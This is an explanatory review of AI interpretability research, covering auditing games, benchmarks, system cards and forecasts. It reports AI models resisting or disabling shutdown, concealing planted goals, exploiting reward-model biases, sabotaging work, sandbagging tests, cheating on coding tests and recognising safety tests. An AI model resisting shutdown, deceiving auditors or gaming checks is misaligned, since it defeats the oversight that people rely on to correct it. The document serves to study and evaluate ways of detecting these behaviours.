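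In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team would instead pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for each one, and try the simplest methods first. It still values curiosity, but suggests limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks before checking whether the findings help with some task.

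The team gave several reasons for the change. Sparse autoencoders still make large errors, and models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use. Backup mechanisms make it hard to interpret experiments that disable parts of a model. Many behaviours people now worry about involve long chains of reasoning and tool use, which most existing methods handle badly.

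The team also drew on its own experience. It had spent much of 2024 trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but felt this had taught it little about whether the features were useful. It learned far more from comparisons on practical tasks.

Its main example came from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests. The best method was a steering vector made from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse features did not beat it. This is only one case, but it extends the pattern beyond the small open models in the earlier studies.

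In another case, the team wanted to know why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations. Confusion doesn't explain every such case, since some OpenAI models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

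### The case for full understanding

Within days, Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder and its sparse circuits, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He was giving his own opinion, not his employer's. He argues that understanding a mechanism is especially valuable when several explanations fit the same behaviour, for example when it isn't clear whether a model is scheming. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning. In his view, people who know why the method works are more likely to foresee the failure.

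Gao disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and measure how much its performance drops. He says the strongest tests of this kind give every existing technique "a score of precisely zero". Such tests can therefore measure a lot of future progress, but the scores also show that the goal is still far away.

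As evidence of progress, Gao compares the GPT-2 circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John" with the circuits in OpenAI's sparse models. The GPT-2 circuit has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is awkward, because his team trained the sparse models to be easy to read. He hopes that the approach could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, and that studying it would show how to do the same for GPT-2.

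One commenter asked what "full understanding" could mean, arguing that to be certain of even one answer about a model, a person would have to account for the whole model, because something elsewhere in it could overturn the answer. If Gao wants only more dependable answers, the commenter saw little reason to call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic. This is a strong objection to the most demanding version of the goal, but it doesn't show that research towards that goal would be less productive than the alternative.

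A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected to choosing research by its expected impact and whether it will pay off within ten years. The commenter expects this approach to steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, the commenter argues, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Google DeepMind had anticipated a similar objection, that the most important insights come from undirected exploration, and conceded that it might be right. The team answered that many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so one more person would probably do more good on practical problems. It wants some people to continue ambitious research, but admits that it can't easily tell whether too many are doing so now.

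Much of this disagreement is about how to divide researchers between the approaches, which depends on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. The Google DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five. Gao's approach looks better if there is more time, or if AI can do much of the work. Relying too heavily on tasks can also mislead people. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception.

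*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants to do the interpreting, as a compromise. In one prototype, an encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the model using only that list. Developers can measure how accurate the answers are and improve the assistant with more data and computing power. But only the assistant would have any full understanding of the model, and people would still need a way to check answers that they can't verify from the model's behaviour. This problem should be taken seriously because natural language autoencoders produce false details.

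### What the success of probes means for the pessimists

Probes work well enough that companies now use some of them in live products. This refutes the view that a network's activations are too tangled to be of practical use. It also gives some support to Olah and colleagues' claim that features correspond to directions, since a single direction was enough to detect harmful intent almost perfectly. The support is limited because a probe may blend many concepts into one score without finding anything the model uses as a unit. Probes also steered models poorly in AxBench, which is another reason for caution.

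The results with probes barely weaken the case of pessimists who doubted that anyone could *explain* a large network. A probe can detect a harmful request without showing how the model recognised it. Google DeepMind makes the same distinction, counting the use of probes for monitoring as work with "model internals" and reserving "interpretability" for attempts to understand or explain behaviour. On the five tests, probes pass application and often usefulness, but they barely address coverage or faithfulness. They can be reliable only for problems that someone anticipated and trained them to detect.

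Hendrycks and Hiscott expected more from studying patterns across many neurons than from rebuilding a model's reasoning out of its smallest parts, and the results fit that forecast fairly well. Casper's 2023 complaint that interpretability research had produced few practical tools also still partly holds. Probes are practical tools, but researchers were already using them in 2016, so the mechanistic research he was criticising contributed little to their success.

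Nanda's reply to that kind of complaint has fared worse so far. He had suggested that the field lacked useful tools because it had not yet solved superposition. Sparse autoencoders were the leading candidate for a solution, but they performed worse than older, simpler methods on most of the tasks where researchers compared them. Nanda helped produce two of those negative results.

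## Audits of models with planted flaws and checks before release

Sparse features did best when researchers didn't know what they were looking for, which is usually the case in an alignment audit, where investigators search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Developers often run these audits before release. Nobody knows what an ordinary audit missed, so researchers also run auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other people try to find it.

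### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in March 2025. They trained a model to get high scores by exploiting biases in its reward model, the automatic grader used in training, and not to admit this. Teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden goal.

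Interpretability contributed to the teams' success. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes teams identifying the goal by inspecting which sparse features were active, and Amodei wrote that some teams used interpretability tools productively. But the game also included techniques that don't require access to the model's activations. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal information as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. Because the teams could use several techniques, their success doesn't show that interpretability was necessary.

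A person who has learned the answer can't play again, so one game can't provide much more evidence than four teams' results. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that avoids this problem because it can start afresh each time. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

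Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. This is the most direct evidence about which methods led to success, though it concerns agents rather than the original teams. The success rates may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same game.

Outside auditors usually have neither advantage. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that before a model's release, they can generally only send it text and read its replies. Results from the game are therefore more relevant to a company's own audits than to independent ones.

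Anthropic built a second agent to look for any concerning behaviour through conversation alone. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to pick out the real problems. With only ten trials, that result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

### Internal tools against better prompting

AuditBench covers many more flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or by using a method called KTO, which also penalised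 confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which needed no access to activations. That tool uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target model then continues without the usual chat format. Two similar tools, which write the start of the target model's reply or have it write the user's messages, reached 51.6% and 53.2%. When the agent had to think of the inputs itself, it did no better than with chat alone, so much of the gain came from automating that step.

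Five tools used the target model's internals: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change in success with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
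| Example conversations | Imitation only | About zero |
| Example conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit for any of the four types. Steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

Sparse features did help in individual cases. One group of behaviours involved criticising AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In a model trained on documents, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse features. It asked the right questions after seeing features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But on the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

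In another case, the model gave only positive feedback to anyone who worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this flaw. When the agent had the model write messages as a user, the model wrote as users from Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different companies.

Sometimes a tool produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Sparse features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made the connection. AuditBench therefore measures how well a fairly small model uses each tool, and probably underestimates what an expert could do with the tools that examine a model's internals.

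The comparison also isn't entirely fair to the interpretability tools. Removing the chat format works especially well on models trained on documents, presumably because they then produce more documents like the ones they learned from. The best prompting tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on those models. On the hardest group, trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool of either kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. So the benchmark is good evidence that interpretability has not beaten simpler methods at auditing, but those methods don't solve the problem either.

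Failed audits are also hard to count, because an auditor who finds nothing may have missed very little if the planted behaviour is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the unmodified Qwen3-14B also had to be above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 models passed.

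Successful audits can also be misleading. *Pando* (2026) points out that if an auditor can ask unlimited questions, the model may reveal its secret, leading people to wrongly credit a tool used in the same investigation. *Pando* therefore limits the number of questions and controls whether the model explains itself. The hidden rule is a known decision tree, so researchers can check whether a tool improves predictions of the model's behaviour.

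But questioning a model doesn't always reveal its flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game in which auditors with access only to models' inputs and outputs couldn't identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

### How the flaw was planted

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, partly because researchers usually plant them by briefly training a finished model on examples of one behaviour. This training can leave a trace in the activations even when the model is discussing something else. For example, a model trained to keep a secret word may represent that word at the start of every reply, so an auditor can find it by looking for a concept unrelated to the conversation.

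Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models, with about a billion parameters, one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk. In the most realistic one, they altered some of the model's original training data and repeated that stage of training, so the quirk developed along with everything else. The other six methods added the quirk afterwards.

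A quirk, such as mentioning submarines, is easier to find in a model that shows it more often, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions showed each quirk about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, mostly by comparing the altered model's activations with the original's.

Some training methods made quirks much harder to find than others did, even though the resulting models behaved alike. The most realistic method often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Quirks were usually much harder still to find in "student" models, which had learned them by imitating the altered models' answers. The other methods did not rank consistently across quirks, tools and models. The main results exclude sparse autoencoders because these gave little valid signal.

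These experiments used much smaller models than commercial ones, so the numbers may not carry over. But they weaken the common inference from auditing games that a tool that finds a planted flaw will also find natural ones. If a tool's score can change this much when the behaviour stays the same, its success on one planted flaw is a poor estimate of its success on a natural one.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

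Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three internal tools on behaviour that models had developed by themselves. To get correct answers to check the tools against, they edited prompts and measured the effect. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code containing a function called randomNum, saying that it returned numbers from 2 to 9 when the range was 2 to 11. The input names had misled the model, which made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses after the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

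They collected many such cases with an automated system. An AI agent then read each conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or sparse features.

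None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two main models. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result when they used agents based on models from three companies, and when they had another AI spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. The tools changed the agents' answers, but misleading evidence offset the helpful evidence.

The NLA's output shows why, since it usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. This also helps explain why the same tools do better in auditing games, where a planted flaw can show up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. An ordinary phrase from the prompt doesn't stand out in the activations, and the auditor still has to work out that it caused the behaviour.

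Anyone could have answered this test's questions by making the edits, so it leaves out the cases where interpretability would be most valuable, such as determining whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. The agents could read activations but not alter them, so they could not use steering. Both main models were also well below the frontier. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the failure a bad sign for harder cases. This seems right, since failing to identify causes that can be checked gives little reason to trust a tool in those cases.

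They also re-examined four published successes of NLAs on Claude, including the case of the unexpected Russian replies. Given only a description of each behaviour, Claude Opus could guess the cause that the NLA had helped to find. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have hinted at them, but the result is a reason to ask an ordinary language model for a hypothesis before crediting an internal tool.

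### A rehearsal of a real pre-release audit

Anthropic has also tested its own release procedure against known flaws. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had trained three to damage Anthropic's work, though not to hide it, and the other two were harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, using the same settings as a real audit. A researcher who audits models for real releases then had two hours to review the results.

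The researcher identified all five models correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each model would do about 3% of the time. The agent's summary and scores, however, singled out only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually recognised the damning conversations individually, but there were too few of them to stand out in the overall results. To use invented numbers, if 2,080 conversations scored 2 for bad behaviour and 20 scored 10, the average would be 2.08, almost the same as 2. The researcher did better by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

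This was a lighter version of Anthropic's audit that examined only the models' behaviour. It is good evidence that an audit without interpretability can catch a model that does little to hide what it is doing, but it can't show whether such an audit would catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

### Internal methods in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the risks it found. Anthropic's cards describe researchers using interpretability methods on models that are, or recently were, among the most capable available. The cards are therefore better evidence than any auditing game that these methods are used on frontier models. But they are weaker evidence that the methods are reliable, because the developer chooses what to report and there is no list of the model's actual problems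 to check the findings against.

Anthropic has steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, and has also used interpretability methods to investigate behaviour directly. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that it "experimented with" using activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse features in such investigations. NLAs also helped trace that model's Russian replies to faulty training data.

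Internal methods had a larger role in the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called its most capable frontier model at the time. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "security bypass", "unsafe/risky code patterns" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers used gradients to estimate which features had most affected an action, rather than relying only on which were active.

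*Section 4a*, a summary of the card's alignment assessment, reports that internal methods regularly showed signs of rule-breaking and concealment when the model's written reasoning showed none. This is the strongest example of such methods giving researchers information they could not get from the model's words. However, the researchers were examining actions that already broke the rules, so the discovery was not purely internal. The internal evidence mainly showed what the model represented as it acted.

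In deciding whether to release a model, a developer would treat an accident differently from a violation that the model recognised as one. Anthropic wrote that the later Claude Mythos 5 sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Behavioural tests could reveal the actions, but they gave weaker evidence that the model understood what it was doing.

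It is hard to know how far to trust these readings. Karvonen and colleagues note that in the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic applies internal tools to questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspected a test or had negative emotions without saying so. Anthropic hedges most of these examples. A feature labelled "guilt" may respond only to descriptions of guilt in the text, and an NLA may describe a motive the model doesn't have. Agreement between several methods is therefore more persuasive than a single reading, though the methods could share the same mistake.

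*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, raises a similar concern about behavioural tests. The models that judge Claude are mostly from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique also argues that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests. It claims that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe. Internal methods could help with unwritten reasoning, but an NLA wouldn't solve the problem of shared assumptions, because it begins as a copy of the model it describes.

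### Whether release decisions depended on them

Amodei predicted in 2025 that a "brain scan" for models would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable systems. Anthropic now uses interpretability in testing, but there is less evidence that its release decisions have depended on it.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July, Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk to be very low. The card's summary supports Anthropic's view of the model's alignment with an automated audit of behaviour and monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The analyses of internals take up about five pages in a part of the card on how reliable the assessment is. Anthropic therefore seems to use them mainly to check whether it can trust the behavioural results, for example whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

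Mythos Preview came closer to having a check of its internals as a condition of use. The summary in *Section 4a* describes a new 24-hour period of alignment testing, involving interpretability staff, before the model became available in Anthropic's own agentic tools. But the decision concerned use within the company, and the tests also covered behaviour. This doesn't show that an activation reading alone could have kept the model out of those tools.

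Internal analyses can be valuable even when they only support the behavioural tests, because Anthropic might have delayed a release if they had strongly contradicted those tests. The closest way to check that they would catch a real problem is to plant a flaw in a model, but the benchmarks show that passing one such test is weak evidence that a method will pass the next. Barez and colleagues likewise consider it unclear whether current internal methods are enough for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

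All these examples come from one company, so they don't show how OpenAI or Google DeepMind uses interpretability when deciding whether to release a model.

### Probes in live products

Companies use probes in live products for a narrower task than auditing. The probe is usually there to detect whether a request or answer belongs to a predefined category, such as requests for help with a weapon. Unlike an NLA, a probe needs so little computation that a company can run it all the time.

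Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That adds 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. An alarm would therefore be a poor reason to ban a user automatically, but the probe could still be useful for choosing which requests to send to a slower, more accurate check, which would have to examine about 10,000 requests instead of a million.

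A company can learn the false alarm rate by reviewing a sample of flagged requests. To estimate how many harmful requests the probe misses, it also has to review unflagged ones, and it may need to read a great many to find a few. In the example, only 5 of the roughly 990,000 unflagged requests are harmful. Live use can provide far more data than an auditing game, but it doesn't reveal the missed cases unless someone looks for them by means other than the probe.

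## Forecasts with dates or probabilities

Most predictions about interpretability have no date or probability, which makes them hard to score. A few people have made forecasts precise enough to check, and the dates for some of those have passed.

### Casper's predictions for Anthropic's 2024 paper

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. That paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Claude 3 Sonnet and came out on 21 May. Casper judged his predictions in *EIS XIII*, a post he published the same day.

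| What the paper would do | Casper's probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| Amplify or weaken hand-picked features to test their labels | 95% | Yes |
| Show a hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that appears in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
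| Fine-tune a model through its sparse features and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| Show that a model loses unwanted abilities when it runs through the autoencoder | 20% | No |
| Use poor reconstruction as a warning of unusual inputs | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that does not appear in the autoencoder's training data | 5% | No |
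| Make arbitrary edits to a model, not ones chosen to suit the features | 5% | No |

Researchers had already done the first three kinds of work. Casper expected Anthropic to repeat them but not to show that sparse features could compete with other methods, and all ten of his predictions were correct.

He still concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. In his scoring, the paper gained 1 − *p* points for doing something he had given probability *p*, and lost *p* points for not doing it. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the seven failures subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This total equals the number of successes, 3, minus the number he expected, 3.74.

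A shortfall of 0.74 is a weak reason for disappointment. If the ten items were independent, which is only roughly true, this exact set of results had about a 25% chance under Casper's probabilities, higher than any other set. The results reflect well on his forecasting. The average squared difference between his probabilities and the outcomes (1 for yes, 0 for no) was 0.022, while answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

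Casper scored his own predictions, though, and one ruling was debatable. He counted Anthropic's safety-related features as an example of a useful type of task, but not as finding and fixing a harmful behaviour, because Anthropic hadn't shown that its method could compete with others. A reader asked whether the steering experiments already counted as a practical task. Casper replied that Anthropic had chosen edits that suited its features instead of starting from a fixed list, and hadn't compared them with any other way of changing a model.

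Another reader pointed out that outsiders could run some of the missing experiments, but not the one on a large commercial model. This is a fair point, since the paper's main achievement was passing the application test, and most of Casper's harder items were about usefulness.

### Two follow-ups

Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* gave researchers another year, until 26 May 2025. A yes required public evidence that people had done at least eight of the ten things on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. Manifold users bet play money, and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. The question resolved to no, but only 18 people had traded on it, and its creator presumed the answer and waited a few days for objections. Three of the ten had already happened, so the answer would be no even if researchers had done four of the seven harder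 ones.

By October 2024 Casper had become more hopeful. He made eight new predictions about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, each requiring the method to compete with suitable alternatives. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appears in the training data, and 10–20% to each of the others. Neel Nanda had also asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within the next year. The forecast stood at 63%, which Casper thought was surprisingly low.

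A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected to predictions about "the next paper" because they depend on what a team decides is worth publishing, which might be negative results. Five months later, the team reported negative results in which plain probes beat sparse features at detecting harmful requests. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) describes the pessimism that followed this and other comparisons, and the continued interest in using the features to generate hypotheses.

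Casper's optimism in October 2024 has therefore proved less accurate than his caution in May. The Metaculus question is harder to judge from the general trend, because a single clear win would resolve it as yes, and sparse features did win a few narrow comparisons. Jørgensen and Hansen's more favourable results on steering came only in 2026.

### Amodei's goal for 2027 and his longer bet

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he wrote that, given the field's trajectory at the time, he would "bet strongly" on an "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years (2030–2035), meaning a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems.

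A company can sensibly aim for something it has only a 30% chance of achieving, so missing the goal would not show that Amodei had misjudged the odds, although people often quote the goal as a forecast. The bet is a forecast, but "strongly" could mean 75% or 95%, and he will be clearly wrong only if 2035 passes without such a tool.

The goal's deadline is also unclear. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year, which would have left Anthropic less than three months as of early October 2026, or the end, which would have left almost fifteen.

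The wording of the goal is an even bigger problem, because "reliably", "most" and "problems" have no agreed measure. Suppose a model has 90 minor faults and 10 dangerous ones. A tool that finds only the 90 minor ones has detected most of the problems, but nobody would want to depend on it. One tool might also find the same 60 of the 100 faults every time, while another has a 60% chance of finding each fault on each attempt. Both find most of the faults on average, and it isn't obvious which is more reliable.

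Both the goal and the bet concern reliability. To settle either convincingly, researchers could collect the serious, unplanted faults that came to light after several frontier models were released, and check how many an interpretability audit had reported beforehand. The audit would need to have found well over half, with few false alarms. Nobody has published such a result. In the audits that researchers can score, tools that examine a model's internals have rarely beaten better prompting, so the goal looks very unlikely to be met by the start of 2027 and doubtful by the end of that year.

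Amodei called this a race because he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical assessment of that forecast, quotes Anthropic's March 2025 statement to the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. If his forecasts for AI and for interpretability are both right, companies could have extremely powerful AI for years before they have a dependable way to examine it. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two and that they could use part of it for interpretability, but on his own figures that might not be enough.

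### Nanda's opposing forecast

In May 2025, partly in response to Amodei, Nanda argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. His standard was much higher than Anthropic's goal. By "reliably" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he was mainly discussing superintelligence, AI far smarter than people. A tool that found 80% of the problems in 2027 models could meet Anthropic's goal without contradicting Nanda.

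Proving him wrong by testing would be very hard. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than one deceptive model in 1,000, researchers would have to see it catch about 3,000 in a row, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Those models would also have to resemble a real deceptive superintelligence, and nobody has one to compare them with.

In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda told Rob Wiblin about a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the stored fact. Later work suggested that the edit had only drowned out the original fact. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". According to Wiblin, Nanda still valued the experiment but thought it showed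 how easily people become overconfident in one of several possible explanations.

Nanda's forecast covered only research by humans and made an exception for major breakthroughs. He felt unable to predict what huge numbers of AI systems doing research might discover, and he thought such systems could well exist before superintelligence. If they solved the problem, his forecast would technically still hold, but his practical conclusion would be wrong.

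Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, takes a more hopeful view, though not in direct reply to Nanda. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and activations, so everything that happens inside is observable "if we just knew how to look". Nanda agrees that this access is an enormous advantage but disagrees with Goodfire about how far people will get with it.

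In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability is "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it is "a medium big deal". The second half is a forecast about usefulness. It would gain support if internal methods repeatedly caught serious problems that simpler methods missed, and lose support if they kept performing worse than simple baselines. He gave no date, and "medium" is vague.

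Wiblin's summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if they combine interpretability with other safeguards. That would still miss almost one concept in five at any given moment (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The summary also calls the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Researchers were still arguing about this a year later. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches in their *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* proposal for a 2026 machine learning conference. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview, reports that researchers had given up hope of finding one true technique, but that the field was starting to feel exciting again.

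### Markets due by the end of 2026 or 2027

Yudkowsky's Manifold question *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful...* is about patterns inside models that would have been unfamiliar in 2006. It closes at the end of 2026, and on 9 May 2026 it stood at 26%, with 789 traders. Yudkowsky decides the result himself. He has ruled out stored facts, as well as maps of where places are and standard statistical methods such as linear regression, even if a model developed them without help. He wants some insight into how these models do what older AI couldn't, such as talk like a person.

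This question is about faithfulness, and one well-supported discovery would be enough for a yes. The best-known findings in Claude would probably not qualify, because the ideas were already familiar. Identifying Texas as a step towards the answer "Austin" and choosing a rhyme in advance are both familiar ideas, and the J-space attracted attention because it resembled a theory neuroscientists already had in 2006.

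Nanda describes a study in which researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a network that plays chess better than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. This partly answers Filan's old doubt that people could learn anything new from the insides of a game-playing program. But AlphaZero isn't a language model, so the study can't resolve Yudkowsky's question. A low price on this market is weak evidence about whether interpretability is useful, because a tool could catch many dangerous models using only concepts that people knew in 2006.

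Manifold's *AI honesty #3*, a question on whether there will be a working definition of deception and interpretability tools that detect it by 2027, is closer to Amodei's goal. Its creator wrote that a tool with almost no false alarms would count if it caught 30% of deceptions, but not if it caught 1%. This is a fairly low bar for reliability, and a tool could meet it and still fall short of detecting "most" problems. The creator did not choose a benchmark, so the answer may depend on the test. A probe might easily catch 30% of the lies that researchers have told a model to tell, but far fewer of the lies it tells without being told to.

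### Forecasts for 2028 and beyond

The Manifold market *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get* covers income from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. On 1 July 2025, its 16 traders gave a 64% chance to revenue of $10 million or more, and 5% to $1 billion or more. The market's creator will make a best estimate of the revenue, in 2022 dollars, on 1 January 2030. Only work that explains a network's computations in fine detail counts, so income from simple probes might not. High revenue would show that customers want explanations, but it is an indirect measure of usefulness because they might pay for explanations that are inaccurate or no better than a cheaper method.

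Manifold also has a market on fully understanding GPT-2, which would test coverage and faithfulness on a model far behind the frontier. A yes requires a broad and lasting consensus that people can explain, predict and manipulate the model's behaviour in terms of its mechanisms. The market stood at 33% on 19 April 2026, but that number means very little. There were only eight traders and no deadline, and one trader pointed out that the title is about what percentage of the work is done, while the rules require all of it to be done.

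Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, made the boldest dated forecast. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, which came after Amodei's essay, the hosts asked whether people would ever confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights, and in what year. Ho answered, "In 2028 we're gonna figure it all out," and told them to hold him to it. He added that this might require new ideas about what a network's basic units are.

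Ho has a commercial interest in his forecast being true. His best evidence was that Goodfire's methods had worked on R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and that AI systems get better at labelling features as they become more capable. The R1 work is evidence that the methods can be applied to large models, but his forecast requires them to explain nearly all of a model faithfully. A fair test, based on Gabriel Goh's 2019 standard, would be whether someone can replace a frontier model with a human-readable version by the end of 2028 without losing accuracy. In late 2025 Leo Gao said that every existing technique scored zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so Ho's forecast will probably fail unless AI systems do much of the research.
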